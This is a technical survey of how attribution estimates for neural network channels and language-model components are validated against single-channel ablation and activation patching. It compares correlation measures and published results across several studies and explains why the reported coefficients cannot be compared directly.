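Finally, the coefficient is undefined if either list is constant, because the denominator is then zero. A bad method can produce a constant list. For example, gradient-based estimates are all zero for the small network that computes the larger of two inputs. Software typically returns "not a number" in such cases, and an analyst who drops those images before averaging removes some of the method's worst failures.

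### What other measures would show

Each alternative discards different information. The table shows six measures for the long-tail example, in which the 99 ordinary channels are independent and normally distributed, and for a case where every estimate is exactly twice the drop.

| Measure | Question it answers | Long-tail example | Estimates twice the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | How closely do the points follow some straight line? | 0.80 | 1 |
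| Spearman | Do the two lists agree on order? | 0.03 | 1 |
| Kendall | How many more pairs of channels are in the same order than in opposite order, as a share of all pairs? | 0.02 | 1 |
| Slope | How much does the drop rise when the estimate rises by 1? | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Root mean squared error | How far is a typical estimate from the drop? | 1.41 | as large as a typical drop |
| Top-10 overlap | How many of the ten largest drops are among the ten largest estimates? | about 2 | 10 |

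Kendall's coefficient counts pairs. With C pairs in the same order in both lists, D pairs in opposite order and n channels,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a Kendall's τ of 0.6 means that the method ranks the more important of two channels higher 80% of the time. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, preferred τ to Pearson for a related problem, testing whether a network's training loss right after pruning predicts its performance after retraining. People use that loss to choose between candidates, so only the order matters. The paper counted a criterion as valid if τ was above 0.2 and the p-value was below 5%, which is a low bar because a τ of 0.2 still leaves 40% of the pairs in the wrong order.

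They also count how many randomly pruned networks end up better than the one with the lowest loss. The equivalent for channels would be to count how many have a larger drop than the channel with the largest estimate. This tests the choice a user of the method would make, and a long tail can't inflate the count.

The slope of the regression line of the drops on the estimates equals r times the standard deviation of the drops divided by that of the estimates. For the four channels at the beginning, the slope is 1.6, so differences between estimates are too small by more than a third, which the coefficient of 0.98 does not show. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, the estimates are right on average at every level where the line fits. A slope below 1 can result from either estimates that are too large by a constant factor or random error in the estimates.

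Mean error is the strictest of these measures because it penalises every departure from the actual drop. Of the measures in the table, only mean error and the slope need both lists in the same units. Top-k overlap is close to what readers of an explanation see, but it ignores everything outside the top k, and a tiny difference between the tenth and eleventh channels can change it.

### The same test for input features

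Most experience with correlation as a test of attributions comes from input features such as pixels and words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, remove features, measure the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlate the drops with the relevance scores φ_i that a method assigns. In symbols, with p for that probability,

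corr over i of ( φ_i , p(x) − p(x without feature i) )

Cheng and colleagues used this protocol with channels in place of input features and a class score in place of the probability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put "true" influence in quotation marks and call the effect of removal a "proxy notion of importance".

The test that Ancona and colleagues built around their Sensitivity-n removes groups of n features at a time. For each input and each n they draw 100 random groups S and compute

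corr over S with |S| = n of ( Σ_{i∈S} φ_i , f(x) − f(x with S set to zero) )

They then average over about a thousand inputs and repeat this for values of n from 1 up to about 80% of the features. In all their experiments, the correlation for single-feature removal was perfect at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew, and integrated gradients did better on large groups. On an image of a handwritten zero, deleting the pixels that single-pixel removal ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting those ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered it more. So the best method under this test depends on how many features one removes, which is always one in single-channel ablation.

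Sensitivity-n requires the estimates for a group of n features to sum to the change in the score, but the correlation only measures how close the relationship between the two is to a straight line. A method that doubles every correct estimate therefore violates the property and still passes the test. Adding a constant c to every estimate also leaves the correlation unchanged, because it adds the same n·c to every group of size n. Mixing group sizes in one correlation would reveal such a shift. Integrated gradients guarantees an exact match only when n covers all the features, but then there is only one group, so the correlation is undefined.

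Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness by the same formula but replace the zeros with a chosen baseline, such as the mean of the training data. They fix the group size, sample groups at random, and warn that this sampling may make the estimate inaccurate. Applied to single channels with the dataset mean as the baseline, their definition is the mean-ablation protocol.

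Whether a Pearson correlation favours single-feature score drops or Shapley values depends on which groups of features one removes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with the notices in which US lenders must state the main reasons for refusing credit. One bank's researchers proposed naming the k factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this choice also maximises a Pearson correlation between the score drop when a group of factors is replaced and the fraction of the named factors that are in that group. This holds when the groups are drawn with particular probabilities, which favour very small and very large groups.

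Later work has criticized these metrics. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used reliability tests from psychology. One checks whether different metrics, applied to the same attribution method, agree on which images it explains well. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the result was that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity. They also quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some fidelity metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

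*AttributionLab* (2023) compares metrics with a designed ground truth. In one of its synthetic settings, the ranking of methods by average Sensitivity-n correlation agreed much less with that truth than in a simpler setting, and the curves of several methods crossed repeatedly. The test did detect a serious fault in DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, which often got the sign of a pixel's contribution wrong and had a negative correlation. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) concludes more generally that correlating output changes with importance scores does not guarantee faithfulness to the model's exact behaviour.

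Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a model that gives a score of 20 when four features are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that assigns them those four numbers has zero error and a Pearson correlation of 1. Yet keeping only its top two features reduces the score to 1, while keeping only the third and fourth leaves 6. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics test different claims, and that which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used. This seems right, and it also applies to channels. A correlation of 1 with single-channel drops is no evidence that the top channels are enough for the decision.

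### What to report

A scatter plot of drops against estimates for a few randomly chosen images reveals most of these problems. It should include the line where the two are equal, so that readers can see a wrong scale or a shift. The slope and intercept of a fitted line measure both. Pearson and Spearman should be reported together, since a large gap between them often indicates an outlier or a curved relationship. Inactive channels can inflate both coefficients, so it helps to report them for active channels only as well, alongside those of a simple baseline.

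A paper should also report whether it computed one coefficient per image and layer or pooled images and layers, how it averaged the coefficients, how widely they varied between images, and how it handled undefined ones. Reporting this requires no further ablations, because the two lists the experiment has already produced are enough.

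## Image networks: estimates compared with single-channel ablation

Published correlations between attribution estimates and single-channel ablation on image networks range from about 0 to 0.999. Most come from four papers, published between 2016 and 2022, that established the practice. The papers use different methods of removing channels, different scores and different sets of channels, so the coefficients mean little without the details of each experiment.

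### Ten filters per image

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran their test on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. They took 100 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each image, they found the ten filters with the highest conductance and measured how much the class score dropped when they zero-ablated each one.

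They compared these drops with four estimates. Two are the plain activation and gradient times activation. The other two follow the network while the input changes gradually from a black image (t = 0) to the photograph (t = 1):

conductance of k = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂a_k) · (da_k/dt) dt

internal influence of k = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂a_k) dt

Conductance multiplies the slope of the score by the change in the unit's activation at each step, then adds up the products. A filter's conductance is the sum over its positions. Dhamdhere and colleagues write the formula as a sum over pixels, which gives the same total and also shows how much each pixel contributes. The conductances within a layer add up to the photograph's score minus the black image's score. Internal influence, which Datta and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the slope and ignores how much the activation changed.

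The table gives the correlations and the value each estimate would take if the score were a weighted sum of the filters. In that case, zero ablation would lower the score by w·a, where w is the filter's weight and a is its activation on the photograph. The filter's activation on the black image is a₀.

| Estimate | Pearson correlation with the score drop | Value for a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
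| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | w·a |
| Conductance | 0.79 | w·(a − a₀) |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | w |
| Activation | 0.07 | a |

The order is roughly what the linear case predicts. In that case, gradient times activation equals the drop, conductance differs from it by w·a₀, and the other two methods each leave out a factor. Conductance would match an ablation that replaced the filter's activation with its response to a black image. Some of the gap between 0.79 and 0.92 may therefore come from using zero as the replacement value.

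Differences in grid size are probably a second reason the figure for plain activation is so low. The ten filters can come from different layers, and GoogLeNet's grids shrink from 28 by 28 to 7 by 7 across those layers. If activations are summed over positions, as conductances are, a filter in an early layer gets a large total just because its grid has sixteen times as many positions.

One-at-a-time ablation favours gradient times activation, so Dhamdhere and colleagues use the test only to separate conductance and gradient times activation from the two weaker estimates. This is reasonable, but it means the results don't support choosing conductance over gradient times activation, which is simpler.

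The choice of filters makes the comparison harder to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected the ten filters using conductance, one of the methods under test, and then "repeated this process" for the other estimates. This could mean that they selected ten filters separately for each estimate, in which case the four coefficients describe different filters. It could also mean that they compared all four estimates on the same ten, in which case the selection may have put conductance at a disadvantage.

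In the earlier example with normally distributed values, keeping only the 10% of channels that a method ranked highest lowered its correlation from 0.9 to about 0.65. An equally good method whose errors are independent of the first method's would fall only to about 0.76 on the same channels, because the selection narrows the range of its estimates indirectly. Selecting ten filters out of 5,484 is far stricter, though a long tail in the estimates could offset the effect.

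Dhamdhere and colleagues also give quartiles for internal influence, 0.38 and 0.61. This suggests that they computed one coefficient per image, each from only ten points, and then averaged them. The mean over 100 images is fairly stable, but the coefficient for any single image would be very uncertain.

When they removed several filters together, in order of conductance, the predicted class changed after 3.7 filters on average. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction on only five images. This is good evidence that conductance identifies filters that matter, but they don't report these counts for gradient times activation, the only estimate that beat conductance on single filters.

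All these figures are from the 2018 version of the paper. In the ICLR 2019 version, Dhamdhere and colleagues justify conductance by examples, axioms and a feature selection test, and no longer list ablation as a justification. They also describe an alternative that needs less computation, which treats the layer's activations as the input and applies integrated gradients from there. It takes one backward pass per step. The computation needed for conductance had limited the ablation study to 100 images.

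### The pruning oracle

Pruning removes filters permanently, so researchers measure each filter's importance over a dataset instead of a single image. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) ablated each channel in turn, recorded the change in the network's loss and called the resulting measure the oracle. The loss is the error that training minimises, which for a classifier is usually the negative log probability of the correct class, averaged over images. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, so one round of the oracle takes 4,224 passes through the data.

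They defined a signed version of the oracle and an absolute one, and used the absolute change for their correlations because it gave better pruned networks. In the 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues square the change instead. With E for the loss of the intact network and E_k for the loss with filter k set to zero, the importance and its first-order estimate are

I_k = (E − E_k)²

Î_k = (Σ_p a_k(p) · ∂E/∂a_k(p))²

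The estimate is the square of gradient times activation, using the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. It is usually called the Taylor estimate because it comes from a Taylor expansion. In both years, the oracle leaves out the sign of the change in loss, so a filter whose removal raises the loss by 0.1 counts the same as one whose removal lowers it by 0.1. These correlations therefore cannot detect an estimate with the wrong sign.

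The loss also gives images very unequal weights. Suppose removing a filter from a two-class classifier reduces the correct class's lead over the other by 3 points. The loss rises by about 0.0009 if the lead was 10, but by about 1.8, some 2,000 times as much, if the lead was 1. The drop in the class score could be the same on both images. The oracle therefore mainly measures what a filter does on images where the network is unsure or wrong.

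In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues used VGG-16, retrained to recognise 200 species of birds, as their main test network. For each estimate, they computed the Spearman correlation with single-channel ablation in each of the 13 convolutional layers and averaged the results. The Taylor estimate averaged 0.73. Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 pruning method that uses second derivatives, averaged 0.59, mean activation 0.56, and weight magnitude, which uses only the size of a filter's weights, 0.27.

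The advantage did not hold on AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier trained on ImageNet. There, the Taylor estimate, Optimal Brain Damage and weight magnitude were practically equal, at 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57. Weight magnitude needs no images, so the gradient and the activations added almost nothing to the ranking within layers on that network.

In VGG-16, the Taylor estimate's correlation with ablation was highest in the first layer, at 0.95, fell to 0.54 in the eighth and rose to 0.77 in the last. This is a reason not to explain a low correlation by depth alone, because the first layer is furthest from the loss and has the most nonlinear steps after it, which might be expected to make the estimate worst there.

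### Within layers and across them

A pruning method has to compare filters from different layers, so both studies also computed one correlation across all layers. In the 2016 study, the Taylor estimate's Spearman correlation on the bird network was 0.73 within layers but only 0.14 across them. The correlation across layers rose to 0.73 when Molchanov and colleagues divided each layer's estimates by the square root of their sum of squares.

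Part of the reason is probably that the 2016 estimate averages gradient times activation over positions, whereas the first-order estimate of the change in loss sums it. For an image of standard size, a channel in VGG-16's first layer has 50,176 positions and one in its last convolutional layer has 196. Averaging therefore shrinks the first layer's estimates 256 times as much as the last layer's. This doesn't affect correlations within a layer, but it can badly distort the ranking of channels across layers.

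In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues multiplied each channel by a gate, a factor fixed at 1, and took the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate, much as Mozer and Smolensky had done in 1988. This derivative is the sum of activation times gradient over the channel. They tested ResNet-101, DenseNet-201 and VGG11-BN on a few thousand ImageNet images, setting one filter at a time to zero. ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 are deep networks in which later layers also receive the outputs of much earlier ones. VGG11-BN is a simpler relative of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread.

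| Network | Estimate | Pearson, mean of layers | Spearman, mean of layers | Pearson, pooled | Spearman, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Taylor | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| ResNet-101 | Weight magnitude | 0.566 | 0.651 | 0.376 | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN | Taylor | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.798 | 0.999 |
| VGG11-BN | Weight magnitude | 0.604 | 0.603 | 0.537 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | Taylor | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.967 | 0.932 |
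| DenseNet-201 | Weight magnitude | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The Taylor estimate beats weight magnitude in every column on all three networks, but its margin varies considerably by column. On DenseNet-201 it leads by 0.1 within layers and by 0.67 when the layers are pooled, so its advantage would be much smaller for someone explaining a single layer.

VGG11-BN is unusual because its pooled Spearman correlation is 0.999 but its pooled Pearson correlation is only 0.798. The estimate puts the filters in almost exactly the right order. Within layers, the Pearson correlation averages 0.964, so the points lie close to a straight line, but the slope of that line probably differs between layers. Differences between layers can also explain why the pooled Spearman correlation is so high. The Spearman correlation for weight magnitude rises from 0.603 to 0.812 when the layers are pooled, although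 weight magnitude gets no better at ranking the filters within any one layer.

Which estimate looks better can also depend on the choice of coefficient and on whether it is pooled or computed within layers. Molchanov and colleagues tried a variant that multiplies each individual weight by its gradient, squares the products and adds them up. On VGG11-BN, its pooled Pearson correlation is 0.843, higher than the gate version's 0.798. But its pooled Spearman correlation is lower, at 0.983, and its Pearson correlation within layers is much lower, at 0.659 compared with 0.964.

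The pooled Pearson correlations for ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 support the claim that the estimate is good enough to choose filters for deletion. They don't support Molchanov and colleagues' stronger conclusion that "we can almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron". A correlation of 0.925 leaves 14% of the variance unexplained even after the best rescaling and shift, and it is measured on the squared change in loss, which doesn't show whether the loss rose or fell.

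Including the channels in ResNet-101's skip connections lowered the pooled Pearson correlation from 0.925 to 0.806. A skip connection adds the output of one block of layers to the output of the next. Removing one of these channels therefore changes the input of several later blocks, so a first-order estimate has more sources of error. The Spearman correlation fell only from 0.965 to 0.946, and the averages within layers barely changed.

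### Before or after batch normalisation

Where one measures a channel can matter more than which estimate one uses. Molchanov and colleagues tested this on the small residual network ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They put the gates for the first convolution of each block either before or after the batch normalisation layer that follows it.

For these filters, the Spearman correlation with the oracle was 0.955 with the gates after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gates before it. Over all the layers, it fell from 0.924 to 0.295. The gates for the second convolution did not move, and their correlation was 0.811 in both cases.

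Molchanov and colleagues attribute the fall to batch normalisation but do not work out the mechanism. A short calculation suggests one. During training, the layer subtracts a channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. If a gate multiplies the channel by 0.9 beforehand, the mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the output stays the same. Small changes to the gate therefore do not affect the loss, and the derivative is practically zero. Setting the gate to 0 still removes all the information the channel carries about the images, which may change the loss a great deal.

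One of their variants, which squares each image's derivative before averaging, fits this explanation. Scaling the channel on one image alone does change the output, because the other images keep the batch statistics nearly fixed. These derivatives cancel when summed over the batch, but squaring them first prevents this. With the gates before batch normalisation, the variant raised the correlation from 0.275 to 0.642 for the first convolution, and from 0.295 to 0.900 over all layers.

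A trained network normally uses fixed statistics, so the derivative no longer vanishes in this way. But setting a channel to zero before the layer still doesn't make it zero after the layer. Its output is β − γμ/σ, where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the layer's learned scale and shift. Anyone studying a network with batch normalisation therefore has to specify whether they ablate before or after the layer, and whether they compute the estimate before or after it.

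### From the class score down to the first layer

In *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, Cheng and colleagues test VGG-16 on single images, one stage at a time. A stage is a group of convolutional layers between two pooling layers, and they use the last layer of each. The first test compares the 512 channels of stage 5 with the class score. Each test of a lower stage compares that stage's channels with the response of a unit in the stage above.

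The comparison covers four ways of computing the estimate. Two multiply the gradient by the activation and take either the average or the maximum over positions. The other two use the gradient alone. These are the Pearson correlations on ImageNet.

| Estimate | Class score, stage 5 channels | Stage 5 unit, stage 4 channels | Stage 4 unit, stage 3 channels | Stage 3 unit, stage 2 channels | Stage 2 unit, stage 1 channels |
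|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, average | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| Gradient times activation, maximum | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Gradient, average | 0.623 | 0.421 | 0.497 | 0.545 | 0.472 |
| Gradient, maximum | 0.454 | 0.456 | 0.567 | 0.594 | 0.606 |

Multiplying by the activation makes the largest difference. Gradient-only estimates range from 0.421 to 0.623, far below both versions of gradient times activation. This is strong evidence against using the gradient alone to rank channels and agrees with the linear case. The table has no row for the activation alone, so it does not show how much the gradient adds.

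The correlation for the average falls from 0.985 at the top stage to 0.895 at the bottom one, so the share of the variance that a fitted line leaves unexplained grows from 3% to 20%. Nonlinearity is the obvious possible cause, but the step from stage 2 to stage 1 crosses one pooling layer and only two convolutions, while the steps above it each cross one pooling layer and three convolutions.

A better candidate explanation is the mismatch between gradient times activation and mean ablation, which is probably larger in the less sparse lower stages. Repeating the test with zero ablation, or with gradient times (activation − average) as the estimate, would show whether this mismatch explains the fall.

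Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of photographs with 20 classes. The correlations for averaged gradient times activation were 0.987, 0.961, 0.932, 0.899 and 0.893, all within 0.002 of the ImageNet values. This suggests that the correlations don't depend much on the choice of images. It is weaker evidence that they would be similar in other networks, because the VOC network was also a VGG-16 and was made by retraining an existing classifier, which may have left the lower stages almost unchanged.

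They conclude that the average works best, and it does in nine of the ten comparisons. In the lowest stage on VOC, the maximum does slightly better, at 0.897 against 0.893. This difference is too small to interpret without knowing how much the coefficients vary between images. They report neither that variation nor the number of images for this experiment.

They also plot every channel's contribution in each stage, sorted from largest to smallest. The distributions have long tails, and a few channels account for most of the effect on a decision. The share of important channels shrinks towards the top of the network. The correlation of 0.985 in stage 5 therefore depends mainly on those few channels and is weak evidence about the ranking of the other several hundred.

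The curves for the estimates and the score drops nearly coincide, but this doesn't show that the estimates have the right size. Each estimate is an average over positions, which in stage 5 makes it 196 times smaller than the sum that approximates the drop, so Cheng and colleagues presumably rescaled one of the curves. If they also sorted the two lists separately, the curves would coincide whenever the distributions had the same shape, even if the large values belonged to different channels.

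### Pairs of channels

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) tests estimates against how much of a decision passes through two channels in different layers, a quantity that single-channel ablation cannot measure. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and divides each unit's relevance among the units below it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed to that unit's input.

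Their basic object is a walk, a path through the network with one unit n⁽ˡ⁾ in each layer l, from the input (layer 0) to the output (layer L). Its relevance is

R(n⁽⁰⁾, …, n⁽ᴸ⁾) = R(n⁽ᴸ⁾) · Π_l R(n⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ | n⁽ˡ⁾)

where R(n⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ | n⁽ˡ⁾) is the fraction of a unit's relevance that goes to a given unit in the layer below. The relevances of all the walks add up to 1. The joint relevance of two channels is the sum over all the walks that pass through both.

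For the reference, they remove the first channel, then the second, then both. With f₁, f₂ and f₁₂ for the resulting scores and d₁, d₂ and d₁₂ for the drops, the joint contribution is

C = f − f₁ − f₂ + f₁₂ = d₁ + d₂ − d₁₂

Suppose removing a lower channel lowers the score by 3 points, removing an upper one lowers it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 6. Then C is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2. If the lower channel affected the score only through the upper one, the joint drop would be 5 and C would be 3, the lower channel's whole drop. If their effects were unrelated, the joint drop would be 8 and C would be 0. C can also be negative, when each channel can compensate for the other's removal.

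Xiong and colleagues compared their measure with three simpler ones: the sum of the two channels' separate relevances, the sum of their activations, and d₁₂, the drop when both channels are removed. The table gives the Pearson correlations with C for pairs of neurons in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and for pairs of channels in VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet images.

| Measure | Digit network, pairs of neurons | VGG-16, pairs of channels |
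|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.528 |
| Sum of separate relevances | 0.457 | 0.0005 |
| Drop when both are removed | 0.196 | 0.043 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.0005 |

Joint relevance is clearly the best of the four, although none of the other three was designed to measure an interaction. Its correlation falls from 0.947 on the small digit network to 0.528 on VGG-16, so the first result would have been a poor guide to the second. On the digit network, the correlation also falls to 0.447 for triples that include an input pixel. Grouping VGG-16's activations into eight clusters per layer, instead of using channels, gives 0.399 for joint relevance and 0.344 for the drop when both clusters are removed, so joint relevance loses most of its advantage.

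The third row matters most for the use of ablation as a reference. The drop d₁₂ is a measured effect of ablation from the same runs as C, yet the two are almost uncorrelated in VGG-16. An attribution method that predicted d₁₂ perfectly would score 0.043 against C, although either could be taken as the true contribution of the pair. Xiong and colleagues do not state what value replaces a removed channel, so the effect of that choice on their numbers is unknown.

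### Why the coefficients cannot be compared

The last table sets out one main result from each study.

| Study | Network | Replacement value | Reference | Channels in one coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016 | VGG-16, retrained on birds | zero | absolute change in loss | one layer | Spearman 0.73 |
| Dhamdhere and colleagues, 2018 | GoogLeNet | zero | drop in class score | ten selected filters | Pearson 0.92 |
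| Molchanov and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-101 | zero | squared change in loss | one layer | Pearson 0.877 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2022 | VGG-16 | average activation | drop in class score | 512 channels of stage 5 | Pearson 0.985 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2026 | VGG-16 | not stated | joint contribution | pairs of channels | Pearson 0.528 |

The first four results are all for some form of gradient times activation, but they don't show that the estimate works better on VGG-16 than on GoogLeNet or ResNet-101, because no two rows differ only in the network. The rows for Dhamdhere and colleagues and for Cheng and colleagues also differ in the replacement value and the selection of channels. The selection alone could account for the difference between 0.92 and 0.985.

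Comparisons within a study are safer because the estimates are tested against the same reference. Gradient times activation easily beat the activation alone on GoogLeNet and the gradient alone on VGG-16. It also beat weight magnitude on all three networks of the 2019 pruning study. The near tie on AlexNet shows that even this ordering depends on the network.

Comparing networks would require running one protocol on all of them, with the same replacement value, score and rule for choosing channels. The 2019 pruning study comes closest, and its results show that two papers could report very different numbers for a reason as trivial as the choice of correlation coefficient. For one estimate on VGG11-BN, the same ablations give a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.798 and a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.999.

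## Language and robot models: fast estimates compared with patching

Researchers who study language models test their fast estimates in much the same way, but on other components instead of channels. Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. The layer adds their outputs to the residual stream. The decision score f is often a logit difference, the pre-softmax score of the correct next token minus that of a wrong one.

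The usual reference is activation patching, with a second input x′ that resembles the original input x but calls for a different answer. The score drop is how far f falls when one component takes its activation from x′. Attribution patching estimates this drop for component n from its activations a_n on the two inputs:

d̂_n = (a_n(x) − a_n(x′)) · ∂f(x)/∂a_n

This is gradient times (activation − replacement value), so the estimate and the reference use the same replacement, unlike gradient times activation and mean ablation. (Most papers report the patched score minus the original one. That reverses the sign of both lists and leaves their correlation alone.)

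Activation patching takes a forward pass for every component, while attribution patching takes only two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, too many to patch one by one.

### What the contrasting input leaves out

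A common test task is indirect object identification. The model reads "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". The contrasting prompt swaps the two names, so the answer becomes "Tom".

Suppose one component signals that the sentence needs a recipient. The model may rely on it heavily, and mean ablation could reveal this if the average came from varied text. But the component has the same activation on both prompts, so patching changes nothing and the drop is zero. In a linear model with weight w, the drop is w(a − a′) for patching and w(a − m) for mean ablation. Patching therefore measures only what differs between the two inputs. The fast estimate is also exactly zero for such a component, so the two lists automatically agree on it.

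The result also depends on which input receives the patch. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives one estimate that uses the gradient from the original input and another that uses the gradient from the contrasting input. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the score is f = min(a, 1), where the activation a is 2 on the original input and 0 on the contrasting input. Patching the original input lowers the score by 1, but the gradient there is 0, so the estimate is 0. Patching the contrasting input raises the score by 1, but the gradient there is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2.

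### A weak correlation for edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, were among the first to plot fast estimates and patching scores against each other. They scored edges, the connections through which one head or MLP feeds a later one, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The fit had a slope of 0.531 and an R² of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

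Scatter alone is enough to make the slope this shallow, although they read it as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. A regression slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. Dividing the slope of 0.531 by the correlation of 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1.02, which suggests that the estimates are not inflated overall, since they vary by nearly the same amount as the measured effects. An edge with a large estimate does still tend to have about half that effect.

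Curvature accounts for at least some of the scatter. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the most extreme estimate and moved its activation gradually from the original value to the contrasting one. The score followed a concave curve, steep at first and then flatter, so the estimate based on the starting slope overstated the total change. The other outlying edges behaved the same way.

They also warn that the estimate is useless when the score is the KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero for the intact model, so it is at a minimum there. Its gradient is therefore zero, which makes the estimate zero for every component.

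Despite the weak correlation, the estimates were useful for choosing edges. Earlier researchers had identified by hand the "circuits", the parts of a model that perform certain tasks. On two of three tasks, keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered these circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses activation patching itself. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-identified circuits are imperfect, so this result doesn't prove that the estimates were right where patching was wrong.

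### Important components with small estimates

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, ranking components by the size of their estimates and then patching them in that order. Overestimating a component wastes one run, but a component they underestimate may never be patched. They therefore looked for the causes of these false negatives and found two.

Saturated attention is one reason fast estimates can differ from patching results. An attention head applies a softmax to its token scores to get a weight for each token. Suppose a token's score is 6 points above the alternative, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and patching moves the score to 6 points below, which gives it a weight of 0.002. The slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the fast estimate for the 12-point change is a fall of 0.03, while the actual fall is 0.995.

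To fix this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all heads and tokens together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of its real size. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This needs one backward pass per layer.

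On one pair of prompts for Pythia-12B, an open language model, the softmax remedy removed most of the false negatives among the attention components. The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Of the three components that the second remedy helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

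### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference and replace the gradient. Their method, relevance patching, runs the network forward as usual but changes the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation:

- A normalisation layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size. The backward pass treats the divisor as a constant.
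- For the smooth activation functions in the MLPs, the backward pass uses the output divided by the input instead of the derivative.
- Some models have gates, which multiply two signals together. The backward pass halves what flows through them.

Linear layers and attention keep their ordinary gradients in these experiments. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

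A simple example shows why the rules might help. If a model normalises a vector by dividing it by its length, and the patch changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the output changes by (−1, 1). The gradient at the start predicts (0, 1), because reducing the first coordinate shortens the vector and dividing by the smaller length cancels the reduction. Treating the divisor as constant gives (−1, 1), and this method is exact whenever the two vectors have the same length.

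The ratio of output to input is the average slope of the activation function between zero and the current input, so it is exact for a change to zero. It can differ in sign from the derivative. For GELU, a common activation function, an input of −1 gives a ratio of about 0.16 and a derivative of about −0.08. Halving at the gates corrects the double counting in f = a₁a₂, where gradient times activation, summed over both factors, is twice the score. These arguments are exact only when the replacement value is zero or the vectors have equal length, and a contrasting prompt guarantees neither.

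Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompt pairs for the indirect object task, using the logit difference between the two names as the score. They computed Pearson correlations with activation patching for eight models from four open families. AtP stands for attribution patching and RelP for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
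|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
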